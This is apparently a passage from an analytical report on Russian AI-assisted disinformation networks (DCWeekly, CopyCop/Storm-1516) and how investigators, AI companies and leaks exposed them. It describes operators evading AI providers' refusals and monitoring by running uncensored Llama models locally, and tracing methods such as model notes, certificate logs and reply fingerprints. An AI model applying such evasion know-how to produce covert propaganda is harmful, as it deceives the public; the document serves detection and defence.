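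Wack and colleagues could still trace many of the rewritten stories to their sources. A story and its source had the same facts, people and quotations, appeared on the same day, and used the same pictures or video. Images are useful clues because rewording the text does not change them.

Some articles also included notes from the model. One, published on the first day of the new method, named OpenAI's GPT-3 as its author. Models often misidentify themselves, so OpenAI's records would be better evidence. Other notes revealed instructions to favour Republicans or to be cynical about NATO. A few included scores for a story's importance, such as 75 for an article about alleged abuses at the US tax agency, so the operator seems to have used AI to choose stories as well as to write them.

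DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it switched from copying articles to having a model rewrite them. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the drop as their baseline. Using the quiet months would have produced a larger figure. Saved effort probably does not explain the rise, because copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. Scoring articles may have sped up selection, and rewriting gave the operator many more sources, since a model could add the desired slant to an ordinary news report. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else in the operation may have changed at the same time.

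**Range of topics.** The researchers used software that estimates how each article divides among 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₈ ln p₂₈)

where p₁ is the share of the article that belongs to topic 1, and so on. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55 per cent, although the paper describes the new figure as almost twice the old one. This measures how mixed each article is, not how many subjects the site covers. A site with 28 articles on 28 different topics would score 0. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site's range had grown.

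The subjects changed as well. A second program rated how clearly each article mentioned a given subject, from 0 to 1. Between June and October 2023, the average rating rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for domestic US news. The rise in guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, so the war that followed the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October does not account for it. But the site had also begun to draw heavily on Fox News, so the change in subjects may partly reflect Fox's coverage.

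Wack and colleagues chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults, who rated how far they agreed with each article's main claim. Both sets increased agreement, the older articles slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copies of professional propaganda, so the result suggests that rewriting by a 2023 model did little to make such propaganda less persuasive. Since the test used only 20 articles on one subject, it could have missed a modest difference.

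### Three hundred sites and a private model

The network grew much faster in 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (September 2025) identified at least 200 new sites that year, besides 94 aimed at Germany that the company had already reported. Most of the 200 posed as local or national news outlets in France and the United States. Recorded Future considers it very likely that Dougan ran them with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

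Recorded Future also concluded that the operators had very likely stopped relying on companies like OpenAI and were running Llama 3, a model that Meta offers for download, on their own servers. They appear to have used an "uncensored" version, from which someone has removed most of the training that makes a model refuse requests. Several pieces of evidence support this:

- At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained about the Western bias of existing models and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama.
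- In a French television interview, the screen showed a program calling Ollama, software for running a model on one's own machine.
- A server connected to Dougan had a login page for a private chatbot.
- An article on *Bayou City News* included a note from the model that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to the March 2023 that Recorded Future gives for the Llama model.

The exact model is much less certain. Recorded Future named two candidates, largely because they were the most popular uncensored versions available. Both have about eight billion parameters, so they can run on a single good graphics card.

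The operation still published mistakes when it ran its own model. One article ended with a note that "this rewrite" aimed to give a clear summary. Another included a request for more context because the text the model had received was confusing. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals also makes it worse at following instructions, so these mistakes may be a consequence of avoiding commercial services. But Llama 3 dates from 2024, and operators can now download much better models, which should make such mistakes rarer.

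The sites' infrastructure linked them, whatever model wrote the articles. The operator registered 35 American sites, including steelcitydaily.com and windycitycrier.com, on 29 January 2025. Most were behind Cloudflare, but Recorded Future traced them to one server. It also found at least 43 disposable email addresses, each used to register a group of the French sites. A fake fact-checking group called Truefact, which published in languages including Turkish and Swahili, shared the American sites' server. One of its pages was on a server in Russia that also hosted Dougan's personal projects.

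To protect the French sites, the operators made backup copies by putting one site's whole address in front of another's, as in franceavanttout.fr.infosdupays.fr. Only someone who controls the second address can create such a name, and certificate logs list it publicly, so each copy was new evidence linking two supposedly independent outlets.

By September 2025, only six of the 35 American sites had carried the network's fabricated stories or appeared in social media posts. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. Someone judging one of those 29 by its articles might have found only ordinary, if slanted, reporting.

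### Later findings and the Dougan leak

NewsGuard's March 2026 figure of 358 sites covers only those that met its criteria for AI content farms, so it is not a full count of the operation. NewsGuard had already linked 167 sites to Dougan in 2024, and Recorded Future found about 300 more in 2025, though some of these have probably closed.

The operation remained active through 2026. *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports attempts to undermine international trust in the Baltic countries' ability to defend themselves. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian impersonation of real news brands, which removes the need to invent a local outlet, rose by 850 per cent in a year.

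The most detailed evidence about the operator comes from data that hackers took from Dougan's computers, including messages, emails and files, and published on 10 November 2026. Hock (2026) reports for the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan's work. In 2022 and 2023 an associate, Yuri Khoroshevsky, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites. Earlier media reports had placed Khoroshevsky in a GRU unit responsible for sabotage and political influence. The payment records date from the DCWeekly period, before the 300 sites of 2025.

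*Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026), also for CORRECTIV, reports that the data includes a simulation of the program Dougan built to distribute AI-assisted articles in bulk. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), written for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, describes messages in the same archive. In one from May 2022, the GRU officer asked Dougan to post two links about supposed American laboratories on his Telegram channel, and Dougan did so immediately.

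An anonymous source gave CORRECTIV the data and said it was incomplete. The reporters checked samples against other information, and one person whose email appears in the archive confirmed having sent it to Dougan. These checks support the archive as a whole but do not authenticate every payment record. The leak confirms much of what Recorded Future and others had inferred from servers and earlier reporting, but investigators cannot count on a similar leak for other networks.

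### What a private model hides

When an operator runs a downloaded model on its own server, no AI company receives its prompts. Meta cannot search the articles CopyCop produces with Llama, link the accounts that ordered them, or ban anyone. The operator also avoids refusals. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead with other tools.

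OpenAI learned this because the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign. Other reports the user submitted mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that the teams ran locally, and described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The Burke Institute's promoters likewise exposed its site by asking ChatGPT for social media posts, although OpenAI's models had written none of the site's articles. AI companies can't see articles written with private models, but operators may still use a commercial service for translation, logos or office work.

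Running a private model doesn't change the registration, certificate and payment evidence. The model also needs its own server, which can become another clue, as Dougan's chatbot page did. Losing the AI company's records matters mainly when an operator has kept its sites' infrastructure separate, because those records might have been the only link between the sites.

### Reading users' prompts

To find these networks, an AI company has to examine what its customers write. OpenAI's reports describe a manager's feedback on draft articles, a user's reason for arguing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, and requests for tax advice from people who gave their occupation as "scammer". The same access would let staff read a reporter's draft about a government or a whistleblower's account of an employer.

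How much a search intrudes on users' privacy depends heavily on how it begins. Suppose a million accounts write news-like articles and 100 of them belong to covert networks. An automated screen that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag about 1,000 innocent users, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to covert networks. Staff would have to read a great deal of legitimate work to identify them. Starting from a suspicious article and searching for its text exposes far fewer people, because the search returns only accounts that produced a matching passage. The inquiry into the Godsin articles began in a similar way, with a lead from Meta.

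A company could limit the intrusion further by storing a short fingerprint of each reply, such as a MinHash signature, and comparing published articles with the fingerprints. Staff would then open an account's conversations only after a match. Heavy rewording would defeat the matching, but the company would hold much less of its customers' writing.

Domestic politics is harder. If the unknown operator of the 37 sites that mostly promoted Democrats used ChatGPT, OpenAI may have a name that reporters have not been able to find. Naming a customer for political writing would set a troubling precedent, especially for a company whose president is a main funder of a super PAC. But OpenAI could report that one account was used to write for all the sites without naming its owner. Readers of the *Kalamazoo Beacon* would learn that it was not an independent newspaper, and identifying the operator would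 be left to reporters, election officials or a court.
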